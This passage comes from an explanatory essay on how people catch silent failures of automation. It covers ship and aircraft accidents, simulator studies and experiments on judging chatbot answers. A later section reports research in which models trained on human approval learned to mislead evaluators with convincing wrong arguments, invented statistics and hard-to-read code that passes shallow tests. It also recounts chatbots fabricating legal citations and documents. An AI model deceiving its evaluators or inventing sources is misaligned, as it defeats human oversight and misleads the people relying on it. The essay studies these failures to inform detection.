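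Their criticism of the single-failure label is not entirely fair, because the NTSB's probable cause also lists poor training, deficient design and inadequate procedures. Their objection to the NTSB's list of opportunities that the officers missed is stronger, since those opportunities are much easier to recognise once one knows where the ship was. Their explanation of the second officer's false report is the least convincing. They suggest that he may have seen no difference between reporting the buoy and reporting that the ship had passed the buoy's position. But the captain had asked whether he had seen it, and a truthful answer would have given the captain evidence that did not come from the GPS.

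The second officer could reasonably have believed the map and still should have checked it, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose he put the chance that the map was badly wrong at 1 in 10,000, and that high red lights were 100 times as likely if the ship was off course. After the lookouts' report the chance would be about 1 in 100, so he could still be confident of his position. But 1% of a $7 million loss is $70,000, which easily justifies spending a few minutes at the Loran-C receiver. If a missing buoy was 20 times as likely off course, the chance would then rise to about 1 in 6. He would have to combine the two clues to reach that figure, and Lützhöft and Dekker argue that he never experienced them as accumulating. He regarded the missing buoy as a first, small anomaly, and suspected the radar.

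### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people aboard. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) begins the sequence of events with the left-hand of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. During the approach, this altimeter gave a height of −8 feet. The altimeter system treated the reading as valid, so the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, kept using it instead of switching to the right-hand altimeter.

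As the aircraft descended from 2,000 feet, the autothrottle went into a mode intended for the last moments before touchdown and cut the engines to idle. The autopilot, which was using the correct height from the right altimeter, kept the aircraft on its descent path by raising the nose further and further as the speed fell.

At first this looked right, because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in close and high, and the crew needed idle thrust to descend and slow down together. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Dutch Safety Board, Dekker (2009), who had also written about the Royal Majesty, calculates that the automation behaved as the crew expected for 70 seconds. The display showed "RETARD", which also appears when the autothrottle reduces thrust for an ordinary descent. There was no failure flag or warning light.

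The crew had noticed a problem with the left altimeter earlier in the flight. They were using the right-hand autopilot, and Dekker argues that their training and manuals would have led them to think this protected them. Pilots could not have learned from the documents available to them that the autothrottle still took its height from the left altimeter.

The aircraft's speed fell below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet, according to a timeline in AeroSafety World (2010), a Flight Safety Foundation magazine. The airspeed indicator showed the fall, and its frame later changed colour and flashed, while the artificial horizon showed the nose rising too high. The crew were finishing the landing checklist and did not react. At 460 feet, 24 seconds after the speed fell below 144 knots, the control column began to shake, which warns pilots that the wings are about to lose lift. The first officer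 pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over the controls and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back. By the time the crew applied full thrust, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover.

The Dutch Safety Board counts the crew's failure to monitor airspeed and pitch among the causes. Dekker puts more weight on what they would have had to notice. The aircraft's behaviour did not change when things went wrong. It kept slowing down when it should have held its speed, and research shows that people find it very hard to notice when something fails to happen. After the accident, the manufacturer's advice in effect told pilots to distrust the automation and watch it more closely. Dekker criticises this advice because it left in place a design in which one faulty sensor could start the same sequence.

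His argument is strong for the first 70 seconds, when there was nothing wrong to see, but weaker for the last 24, when the airspeed was displayed in front of both pilots. The attentional theory of complacency adequately explains those 24 seconds.

The lack of an alert also affected pilots' procedures. A pre-flight guide warned against using the autothrottle for landing with a faulty radio altimeter, and the Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing whether that warning should also apply in flight. Part of Boeing's answer was that an emergency checklist has to start from a failure identified by an alert or fault warning, and this failure produced neither.

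### Compared with a false citation

In both accidents, several instruments measured the same physical situation, so when one was wrong, the others could still contradict it. The crews received some of the contrary evidence without looking for it, as when the lookouts called out the red lights or the control column shook. A lawyer reading the Varghese citation could check a legal database, but nothing from it would appear on the screen unless the lawyer opened it. The ship's closest equivalent to the citation was the console map, which showed no sign of the error when viewed alone.

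In both accidents, the discrepancy also grew over time. The autothrottle fault lasted less than two minutes before the warning, and the ship's positioning error lasted more than 33 hours. A ship's officer who missed the error at one hourly check had a better chance of catching it at the next. The error in a citation fabricated by a chatbot does not grow, so rereading the citation a month later gives no stronger signal.

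Physical events eventually exposed the two older failures, but the Royal Majesty's officers learned where they were only when the ship ran aground, and the stall warning came too late to save flight 1951. No physical event exposes a fabricated citation. Opposing lawyers discovered the error in Varghese by searching for the case, and if they had accepted it, nothing about the case itself would have revealed the error. Generated code is closer to the older systems in this respect, since a program that crashes or returns an absurd result reveals its own fault, at least if someone runs it under the conditions that trigger it.

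### What accident reports leave out

Investigators write these reports after serious failures, so the reports cannot show how often people catch silent failures in time. Flight 1951 is unusual because earlier failures on the same aircraft are also on record. Its flight data recorder showed that the altimeter had malfunctioned twice before, according to AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say*. Albright, in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951*, writes that the autothrottle had cut thrust in this way on two flights in the preceding 48 hours, and that both crews noticed the falling speed and disconnected it. On that account, two of the three crews caught the failure. Three flights are too few to estimate a detection rate, but counting only the crash would give a rate of zero.

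Accident reports also omit failures that nobody notices and that do no harm. If the Royal Majesty's cable had parted an hour before Boston, the ship would probably have drifted about half a mile and docked on time, and the officers might have gone on trusting the alarm. The reports leave out false alarms too, such as when a crew distrusts a working instrument and abandons a good approach, and nobody can calculate d′ without them.

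The reasons crews missed a signal are also uncertain. All three pilots of flight 1951 died, and Dekker acknowledges that records of what people did never fully explain why they did it. The Royal Majesty's officers could testify, but they had reputations to protect, and one of them admitted misleading his captain. In a driving simulator, by contrast, the experimenter decides when the automation fails and can count both the drivers who notice and those who don't.

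## Simulator experiments: how well people catch unannounced failures

In a typical experiment on how people monitor automation, volunteers operate a simplified cockpit or car while software does part of the work. The software performs well for a while, then fails without an alarm. Much of what researchers believe about complacency comes from such experiments.

### Complacency on a desktop flight simulator

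Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they described as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while software monitored an aircraft system for malfunctions. The software missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

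For some participants, the software detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software was constant were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose software varied. When watching the system was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and variation in the software's reliability made no difference.

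The single-task result shows that the malfunctions were easy enough to see. People who missed them while also steering and managing fuel had the evidence on the screen but were attending to something else. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* emphasizes competing tasks because of results like this.

Variable reliability probably helped because it reminded people that the software could fail. But 10 minutes of poor reliability can make people more watchful only if they notice some of the failures. A chatbot that is accurate about famous court cases and inaccurate about obscure ones also has variable reliability, but it will seem equally reliable on both to a user who never looks anything up.

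Real systems may fail far less often than this software did. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) describes an experiment in which the automation failed once, early or late in a 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks at once, another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task, watching a plain display for a rare signal. The people doing all three tasks were worse at catching the automation's failure than at catching engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines without automation. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10.

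The vigilance group also did worse late in the session, although they had no other task. Those who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late. Competing tasks can therefore reduce people's attention, and monotony may do so too. The engine display was perhaps varied enough to prevent monotony. Even without a competing task, someone checking 200 similar citations in a chatbot's output may be doing something closer to the vigilance task than to engine monitoring. The experiment only weakly supports finer distinctions, because a single failure yields very little data from each participant.

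### Compliance and reliance

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe use two terms from Meyer for how people respond to an automatic alert. Compliance means acting on the alert when it sounds. Reliance means relaxing when it is silent, assuming it would have sounded if there were a problem.

False alarms mainly reduce compliance. After enough of them, operators respond late or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Misses mainly reduce reliance. Operators who know that the system misses events keep checking the data themselves, which leaves them less attention for other work. Designers usually consider misses worse, so they make alarms sensitive and accept false ones, which can be very numerous when the events are rare. In some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft, well over half of the alarms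 may be false.

Wickens and Colcombe tested the trade-off on student pilots, 12 in each of two experiments. As a stand-in for flying, the pilots used a joystick to hold a cursor inside a rectangle. They also watched a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, and about half were on a conflicting course. An automatic alert flagged predicted conflicts and was wrong about one aircraft in four. For every 80 aircraft, it missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms in the first experiment, and missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms in the second.

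The pilots did better with the alert that gave more false alarms. Their tracking error was about 11% lower, which fits the idea that they took the alert's silence to mean there was no conflict and gave more attention to flying. The cry-wolf effect was small, and they responded more slowly to conflicts only in some conditions, such as when the tracking task was easy. Their d′ for telling conflicts from safe traffic was 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the pilots in the first experiment.

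The alert accounts for little of that difference, since its d′ was 1.33 in the first experiment and 1.54 in the second. If the alert and the traffic display were independent sources of evidence, the squares of their d′ values would add. The pilots would then have drawn a d′ of about 1.3 from the display in the first experiment and about 3.0 in the second, although the display was the same. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave conflicts more time to develop, but write that the improvement "remains to be explained". The comparison is also less secure because each experiment used different pilots. Wickens and Colcombe describe the direct measure of reliance as rising in one part of the paper and falling in another, so the evidence about reliance comes mostly from the tracking scores.

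An ordinary chatbot has no separate alarm, so compliance and reliance are hard to tell apart. A user who accepts a false citation is both acting on advice and treating the lack of a warning as reassurance. The cry-wolf effect should also be weaker. A pilot who checks the traffic and finds no conflict learns that the alarm was false and trusts the next one a little less, whereas a lawyer who does not look up a false citation has no such reason to trust the chatbot less.

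Trust also depends on how obvious the errors are. Wickens and Colcombe cite work by Madhavan and colleagues in which an aid lost people's trust by failing at tasks that people find easy. Errors that nobody notices should damage trust the least, however frequent they are. Even when people notice errors, they may still rely on the aid too much. According to other studies that Wickens and Colcombe cite, people may keep using an aid that is less than about 75% reliable when they would do better to ignore it.

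### Silent failures at the wheel

In some driving experiments, the automated car moves wrongly, and the driver can see or feel the fault. In others, the car drives smoothly towards something it has failed to detect, and the driver can notice the failure only by watching the road ahead.

Mole and colleagues used the first kind of failure, in which the car starts to drift on a bend. They varied how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing, from about 2 seconds to nearly 20. Twenty staff and students of the University of Leeds each did 192 trials of 15 seconds, and the steering failed in every trial. Drivers took control by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. They left the road nine times, in 0.25% of trials.

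Drivers took longer to respond when the car drifted more slowly. For every extra second before the car would leave the road, they took about 0.64 seconds longer to react, which left 0.36 seconds of additional safety margin. On the fitted line, drivers responded after about 1.1 seconds to a drift that would take the car off the road in 2.2 seconds, and after about 5.8 seconds to one that would take 9.5. One explanation Mole and colleagues consider is that drivers respond to visible error accumulated over time, so a small error over a long period counts as much as a large error over a short one. If so, weak evidence delays detection but does not prevent it as long as the evidence keeps arriving, whereas a reader gets no accumulating evidence that a citation is fabricated.

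In half the trials, drivers also did a nonvisual task, listening for target letters in a stream of spoken letters. The task cut their average safety margin by about 0.1 seconds and made their reactions more variable. A model fitted to the data predicts that if the car would leave the road in 2 seconds, an undistracted driver would take over too late in 1.3% of failures and a driver doing the listening task in 4.4%.

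Mole and colleagues regard these predictions as a best case, because their drivers expected failures and had no traffic to deal with. Other research suggests that people who do not expect to take over are about a second slower to do so. The model predicts that, with that extra delay, the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of failures on two typical bends, one on a rural road and one on a motorway.

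Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, tested 30 regular drivers in a more realistic simulator, also at Leeds, with a real car cab on a moving platform. (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks.) Each driver made two motorway drives of about 12 minutes, with six failures per drive. In each failure, the automation switched itself off and the steering wheel turned by 0.2 degrees, a cue the experimenters chose to be hard to notice. A dashboard icon also changed to show that the automation was off, so strictly speaking the failures were weakly announced, much as the Royal Majesty's was by the small codes on its receiver.

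During one drive, participants only watched the road and read out words on roadside signs. During the other, they also searched for an upward-pointing arrow in a grid on a touchscreen. They regained control after all 360 failures, but took longer when they had the arrow task, averaging 2.18 seconds compared with 1.49 without it. The text of the paper gives the longer time for the drive without the arrow task, apparently by mistake. The centre of the car crossed into another lane after 50 of the failures, 35 of them during the arrow task. In the 10 seconds before a failure, participants directed about 75% of their fixations at the road ahead in the drive without the arrow task and 34% in the drive with it.

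A detection rate of 100% is not very informative here, because a car that no one is steering soon leaves its lane, and the signs of failure become more obvious until the driver notices or crashes. Response time and the distance the car strays are better measures. Louw and colleagues had told the drivers that the automation would fail without further warning, and the drivers got faster with practice, taking 2.21 seconds to respond to the first failure, 1.71 to the second and 1.57 to the third. On a real road, people might be slower because they do not expect a failure, or more alert because the danger is real.

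People sometimes fail to respond in time even when they are looking in the right place. Fifteen of the lane departures happened in the drive without the arrow task, when participants were mostly watching the road. Louw and colleagues compare this with a test-track study by Victor and colleagues, in which more than a quarter of drivers hit a stationary car or a garbage bag while looking at it.

When an automated car misses a hazard but keeps driving smoothly, the driver can't detect the failure from the car's movements. A Rice University press release describes a simulator study in which 60 licensed drivers monitored an automated car for 40 minutes. The researchers told them beforehand to look for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at intersections or were intruding into their lane, and to distinguish these from vehicles that had stopped safely. Even in the first 10 minutes, the drivers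 succeeded at best about 88% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over the session. The release gives only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the drivers became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones or more reluctant to report a danger.

Wang, Yan and colleagues, in *From Awareness to Intent*, varied how visible the missed hazard was. Their 48 drivers each encountered six silent failures on a simulated city route. In three, the hazard was in view from the start, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, it was hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 cases the paper tabulates (about 15%). The table leaves out some cases, since the full design would give 288.

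Drivers took over less often at night than by day, and less often when the hazard was hidden than when it was visible. When they did take over, they had about 0.6 seconds less to spare at night and about 1.1 seconds less with hidden hazards. The parked vehicle or other obstacle came into view 8 to 15 seconds ahead, so an attentive driver could have slowed down as a precaution. A lawyer has a similar reason to be cautious about an obscure precedent.

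Most of the drivers also had a display that drew information over the view of the road. One version put boxes around the objects the car had detected, another showed the car's planned path, and a third showed both. When the car failed to detect a hazard, the box was missing or the path ran through the hazard. Drivers with the boxes rated their awareness of the situation higher than drivers with no display did. Drivers who could see the planned path, with or without boxes, trusted the car more, even though it had failed in every event they were rating. The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, though Wang and colleagues infer an indirect benefit through better awareness. A view with one box missing looks much like a correct view with fewer objects in it. Drivers could detect the error because they could see the real object where the box should have been.

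Simulator experiments can also count false alarms, which accident reports leave out, but only if some trials have no failure. Mole and colleagues made the steering fail in every trial, so a driver who pulled the paddle at random moments would often have been right. They discarded the 2.5% of trials in which drivers took over before the failure began. The low rate of road departures therefore shows that drivers can correct a drift soon enough to stay on the road, but not how well they distinguish a failing car from a working one.

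### Rare failures

Drivers in the experiment by Louw and colleagues met a failure about every two minutes. Outside the laboratory, failures are usually much rarer, and rarity itself makes them harder to catch. Psychologists who study visual search, the task of finding a target among other items, call this the low-prevalence effect. People miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, even when the targets look the same. In the Rice University release, Pat DeLucia, one of the researchers, similarly relates the drivers' performance to earlier findings that people are bad at monitoring for hazards that occur only occasionally.

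One explanation comes from signal detection theory, in which the best criterion rises as targets become rarer. The table shows results for an imaginary observer who has a d′ of 3, treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and always uses the best criterion.

| Share of items that are errors | Errors missed | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 51% | 0.1% |
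| 0.1% | 79% | less than 0.01% |

The share of errors missed rises more than tenfold from the first row to the last, although d′ stays the same. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at a prevalence of 1% would be the same as in the first row, and the observer would again miss 7% of errors. Telling people how serious a miss is might therefore help, as long as their d′ is high enough for extra suspicion to be useful.

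When targets are rare, real searchers may also stop looking sooner, so they see less of the evidence in addition to setting a higher criterion for reporting a target. Someone who saw the sign of an error and dismissed it needs a reason to take it more seriously, while someone who stopped looking before reaching it needs more time or a slower pace.

*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* comes closest to ordinary use, since nothing had gone wrong before the failure. Experiments with frequent failures probably overstate how well people would catch errors from a tool that was nearly always right.

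### Evidence in view

In each of these experiments, the failure was visible to the participant. An engine reading changed, the car drifted, two aircraft converged, or a vehicle that the automation had not detected stood in the road. The experiments therefore measure whether people look, whether they recognise what they see, and how quickly they react. In the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants who only had to watch the aircraft system detected failures efficiently, which shows that people could see the failures if they paid attention.

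A driving experiment would resemble the problem of false citations if drivers saw the road only on a screen drawn by the failing software and had to stop and get out to check the real road. A driver could then watch the screen with perfect attention and still crash. The experimenter would need to record how often drivers got out to look, and would learn very little from glances at the screen alone.

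The slowest drifts and the hidden pedestrians are somewhat like errors that look like correct output, because the evidence is weak at first. But the evidence still grows or comes into view without the driver having to look for it. The pedestrian steps out from behind the parked car whether or not the driver suspected anything, although the driver may then have too little time to react.

### Wrong advice

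Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tested a failure closer to a chatbot's false answer. Participants ran a simulated environmental control process and had to diagnose its condition. Some had a decision aid that gave perfect advice for several trials and then unexpectedly failed, giving one group no advice and another group wrong advice. A control group had no aid.

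This experiment gave each group only one type of failure, which avoided a problem with earlier comparisons. Participants who have seen wrong advice more often than missing advice, or the reverse, may handle the more familiar type better just because they expect it. Here, both groups had seen only correct advice before the failure.

While the aid worked, participants who used it made faster and more accurate diagnoses, with a lower workload, than those without it. When it failed, all three advantages weakened. People whose advice was missing took longer and were somewhat less accurate, while wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of missing advice to complacency and the effect of wrong advice to automation bias.

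Missing advice can serve as a warning. Participants who had received a recommendation on every previous trial could see that this one had none, and the delay suggests that they then worked out the diagnosis themselves. Wrong advice looked like the correct advice before it, so nothing prompted them to do the same. Similarly, an "I don't know" from a chatbot gives the user a reason to search a legal database that an invented case does not.

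Research on alarms had suggested the opposite, that false alarms cause more trouble than misses, a contrast Wickens and colleagues note. One possible reason is that people usually find out about a false alarm. They look, see that nothing is wrong, and resent the interruption. Someone who follows a wrong diagnosis may not find out, at least not straight away. If so, the important difference is whether people discover the error, which depends on the task as well as the type of automation.

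The experiment is an imperfect model of a fabricated citation. The control group had to reach a diagnosis without any aid, so participants who followed wrong advice could presumably have used the same information. They neglected accessible evidence, which fits even the narrow definition of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues propose. A reader of a false citation lacks both the prompt to check and any direct sign of error on the screen, and can reasonably be expected to do no better than the participants, perhaps worse. On the other hand, the participants had seen the aid give only correct advice, whereas many chatbot users have heard that chatbots invent things.

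Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids show lower confidence when conditions are uncertain. In earlier experiments, Wickens and Colcombe tested something similar by giving some alerts a middle level for borderline cases, shown in amber or spoken as "traffic traffic". Pilots were no more accurate overall with the extra level, and in the first experiment their tracking was about 7% worse. Such a signal might help more in a diagnostic aid than in a busy cockpit, but only if the system is less confident when it is wrong.

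Wickens and colleagues measured what happened at the first failure, when participants had no reason to doubt the aid. People adjust once they discover a failure, as the drivers at Leeds did between their first failure and their third. If a chatbot's false citations go undetected, its user may continue for months with no reason to doubt it, like the participants at the first failure.

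## Experiments in which people judge AI answers and code

Participants in the simulator experiments could have checked the road or the engine readings, even when they didn't. People reading a chatbot's answer often have to judge it from only its wording, its argument and what they already know. Several experiments have measured how well people do this, and how much better they do when they also have a picture, a video or a program they can run.

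### Why smooth writing seems true

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), the psychologists Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true somewhat more often. A common explanation is that people mistake processing fluency, the ease with which they take in information, for familiarity, and treat familiar claims as more likely to be true.

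Legible print makes people more likely to accept both true and false statements, but does not change their ability to tell them apart. In signal detection terms, it shifts the criterion and leaves d′ unchanged. Clear prose by a person can be weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who writes clearly about appellate procedure has probably practised it. This does not hold for a language model, so readers who treat its fluency as evidence of accuracy become less suspicious but no better at spotting errors.

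Readers can also miss an error that they have the knowledge to correct. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists now call this the Moses illusion. Readers seem to check a name only loosely against the rest of the sentence, and they miss the error because Moses is another Old Testament figure with a story about water. Few people would miss it if the question named Nixon instead. Warning people about trick questions weakens the illusion but does not remove it.

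Readers can recognize the "Moses" error from memory, which they can't do with the Varghese citation. A doctor reading about a familiar drug also knows the right dose, but the Moses illusion suggests that the doctor could still miss a wrong dose if it were plausible.

### How wording and length change confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones without looking anything up. The researchers gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a language model's answer to each question and its explanation. Some participants got multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, and others got trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. They all estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers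 had picked questions on which the models' internal confidence was spread evenly from low to high, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

The main measure was the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing at random would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how willing they are to accept answers overall. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had average AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. If the evidence for right answers and the evidence for wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.35. A person with that d′ and no bias toward accepting or rejecting would reject 57% of the wrong answers and 43% of the right ones.

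The models' internal probabilities did considerably better, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, or a d′ of about 1.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and also varied the length. The wording strongly affected people's confidence, which rose with the certainty expressed. People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer and the model's certainty. For GPT-3.5's exam answers, the longest explanations had a median length of 115 words and the bare statements about nine.

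Long explanations did not help people spot wrong answers. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, and the statistical test gave moderate support for no difference. So length raised people's trust in right and wrong answers alike, much as legible print did in Reber and Schwarz's work.

These AUCs are low partly because the experimenters assigned "sure" and "not sure" without regard to the model's actual confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the cases where the wording happened to match that confidence, people's AUC improved for all three models. This suggests that readers will use expressions of doubt that reflect the model's actual confidence.

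However, their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and they were told not to look up the answers to the trivia questions. The experiment therefore tested how well people judge answers with very little evidence beyond the text. Today's models answer far more of these questions correctly, but that alone would not help a reader spot the remaining errors.

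### Evaluators at Aveiro

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied how people assess longer answers. The team, at the University of Aveiro in Portugal, put questions to four chatbots in three rounds. Three evaluators, who did not know which chatbot wrote each answer, scored or annotated the answers. Two analysts then scored or annotated the answers themselves before studying the evaluators' comments.

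Evaluators gave higher marks to longer answers and to answers with more references, often without considering whether the references were relevant or real. They also seldom objected to padding. Asked for a mid-May trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, one chatbot suggested three blossom festivals held at other times and mentioned only at the end that the trees would have finished flowering. Evaluators rarely reported such misplaced information. The scoring forms separated correctness from depth, relevance and consistency, but evaluators tended to merge them into one general impression.

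The third round used questions about things that did not exist. Asked about a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education", the chatbot LeChat described its adoption in May 2025. Gemini correctly said there was no such charter, but then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made in the area, and no evaluator objected to the list. This error is subtler than an invented document because the answer's opening statement was true.

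The study's design is weak for measuring how often people catch errors. It had only three evaluators, all from the research team, and the questions and scoring forms changed from round to round. In the first round, a mistake in pasting citations into the evaluators' materials made the team drop its measure of credibility. The study also does not report how often evaluators rejected sound answers. Oliveira and colleagues claim that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, but this effect is hard to separate from the changes in the tasks. The study is more useful as a record of the reasons people gave for trusting an answer. The cues it singles out, length and references, are easy for a language model to produce.

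### Training on human approval

If people approve of answers because of their form, a model trained on that approval could learn to produce the form without the substance. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs score well with the reward model.

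*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how people judged models' output before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct judgments. After a trial period in which they dropped candidates who agreed blindly or were careless, they hired 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students with Python experience for the second.

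For the reading questions, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences. For programming they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded a program for passing the problem's two simplest tests. They chose this rule after observing that evaluators wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average and kept them simple. Passing the two simplest tests predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than passing the whole set.

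Training made people approve more outputs but barely changed how many outputs were correct. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved and the share of all their judgments that were mistaken. Wen and colleagues call the first measure the false positive rate, but in detection theory it would be the miss rate.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgments mistaken, before → after |
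|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The paper's headline increases of 24.1% and 18.3% are differences in percentage points, from the first and last rows. After the first model was trained, its evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

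Part of the change could come from evaluators being more willing to approve answers, but they also seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the general reward, the model was right about half the time both before and after training. If accuracy was 50% in both cases, the error rates imply that evaluators rejected wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than right ones before training, and about four points more often afterward. This corresponds to a fall in d′ from roughly 0.5 to 0.1.

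Evaluators did not put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Their comments help explain the change. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as defending one option and then concluding in favour of the other. The invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted an answer backed by made-up statistics about the economics of open-access publishing because the "statement and statistics" supported it.

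Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some from the trained model passed every one. In one case, a program passed all four of an evaluator's tests and the evaluator was certain it was right, although it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branches. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on their tests.

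Evaluators often looked first for lines that might read past the end of a list, a common mistake that crashes a program. The trained model wrote fewer such lines. It still produced programs that lacked the usual visible faults but computed the wrong result for inputs the evaluators had not tried.

Time limits shaped these results. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In three minutes, an evaluator could look up a few quotations but could not read the whole passage. The experiment therefore measures how often evaluators miss errors when they are rushed, as many paid raters are. A patient reader would probably do better. The models were also small, with seven billion parameters, and two of the three came from the Llama 2 family released in 2023.

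Later work has cast doubt on the training half of the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the published code and found that the software had cut the reading passages so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was given no passage at all, so training could teach the model to sound right but not to be right. When they gave both models the full passage and used a newer model, Llama 3.1, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour did not appear. They tested only the general reward and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

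In the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut, and that programs could not exceed 384 tokens. They suggest that this limit may have led the model to write dense code that people found hard to read. The original researchers told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters often lack the time to check long sources.

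These objections weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. They weaken the finding about the evaluators less, because the evaluators judged the finished outputs and approved nearly half of the wrong programs and about two-thirds of the wrong answers. If anything, cutting the passages made the experiment more like asking a chatbot about something it doesn't know. In most cases the model answered confidently without knowing the answer, and evaluators with three minutes could hardly tell.

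### Planting errors among correct outputs

Planting known errors among correct outputs lets researchers count both the errors people catch and the correct outputs they wrongly reject. *EduPanel* (2026) reports such an experiment on an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on points such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos, then saw the system's scores and reasons and rated how much they agreed with each score. The researchers had changed 26 of these scores by at least two points. The instructions warned that the system could be wrong and told the experts to "verify, don't copy", but did not mention the changed scores.

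The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. These rates give a d′ of 1.13 and a criterion of 0.72, using the formulas from the account of detection theory. The study's AUC of 0.77, calculated from the full range of agreement ratings, implies a similar d′ of about 1.04.

The positive criterion means the experts leaned towards accepting the scores. If they had leaned neither way, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and flagged 29% of the sound scores. Only about a quarter of the scores in the comparison were errors, so if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion would have been about 1.0. The experts would then have caught only a third of the errors. Their actual criterion was lower, so by that standard they were slightly too suspicious. They were too accepting only if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.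 If it does three times the harm, the best criterion would be close to zero. Their misses were due more to limited ability to tell errors from sound scores than to excessive trust.

Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts detected 29% of the smallest distortions, 41% of the medium ones and 55% of the largest. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 10% for all three sizes, d′ rose from about 0.7 to 1.4. The experts still missed almost half of the largest distortions, although they had watched the video and scored it themselves before seeing the system's opinion.

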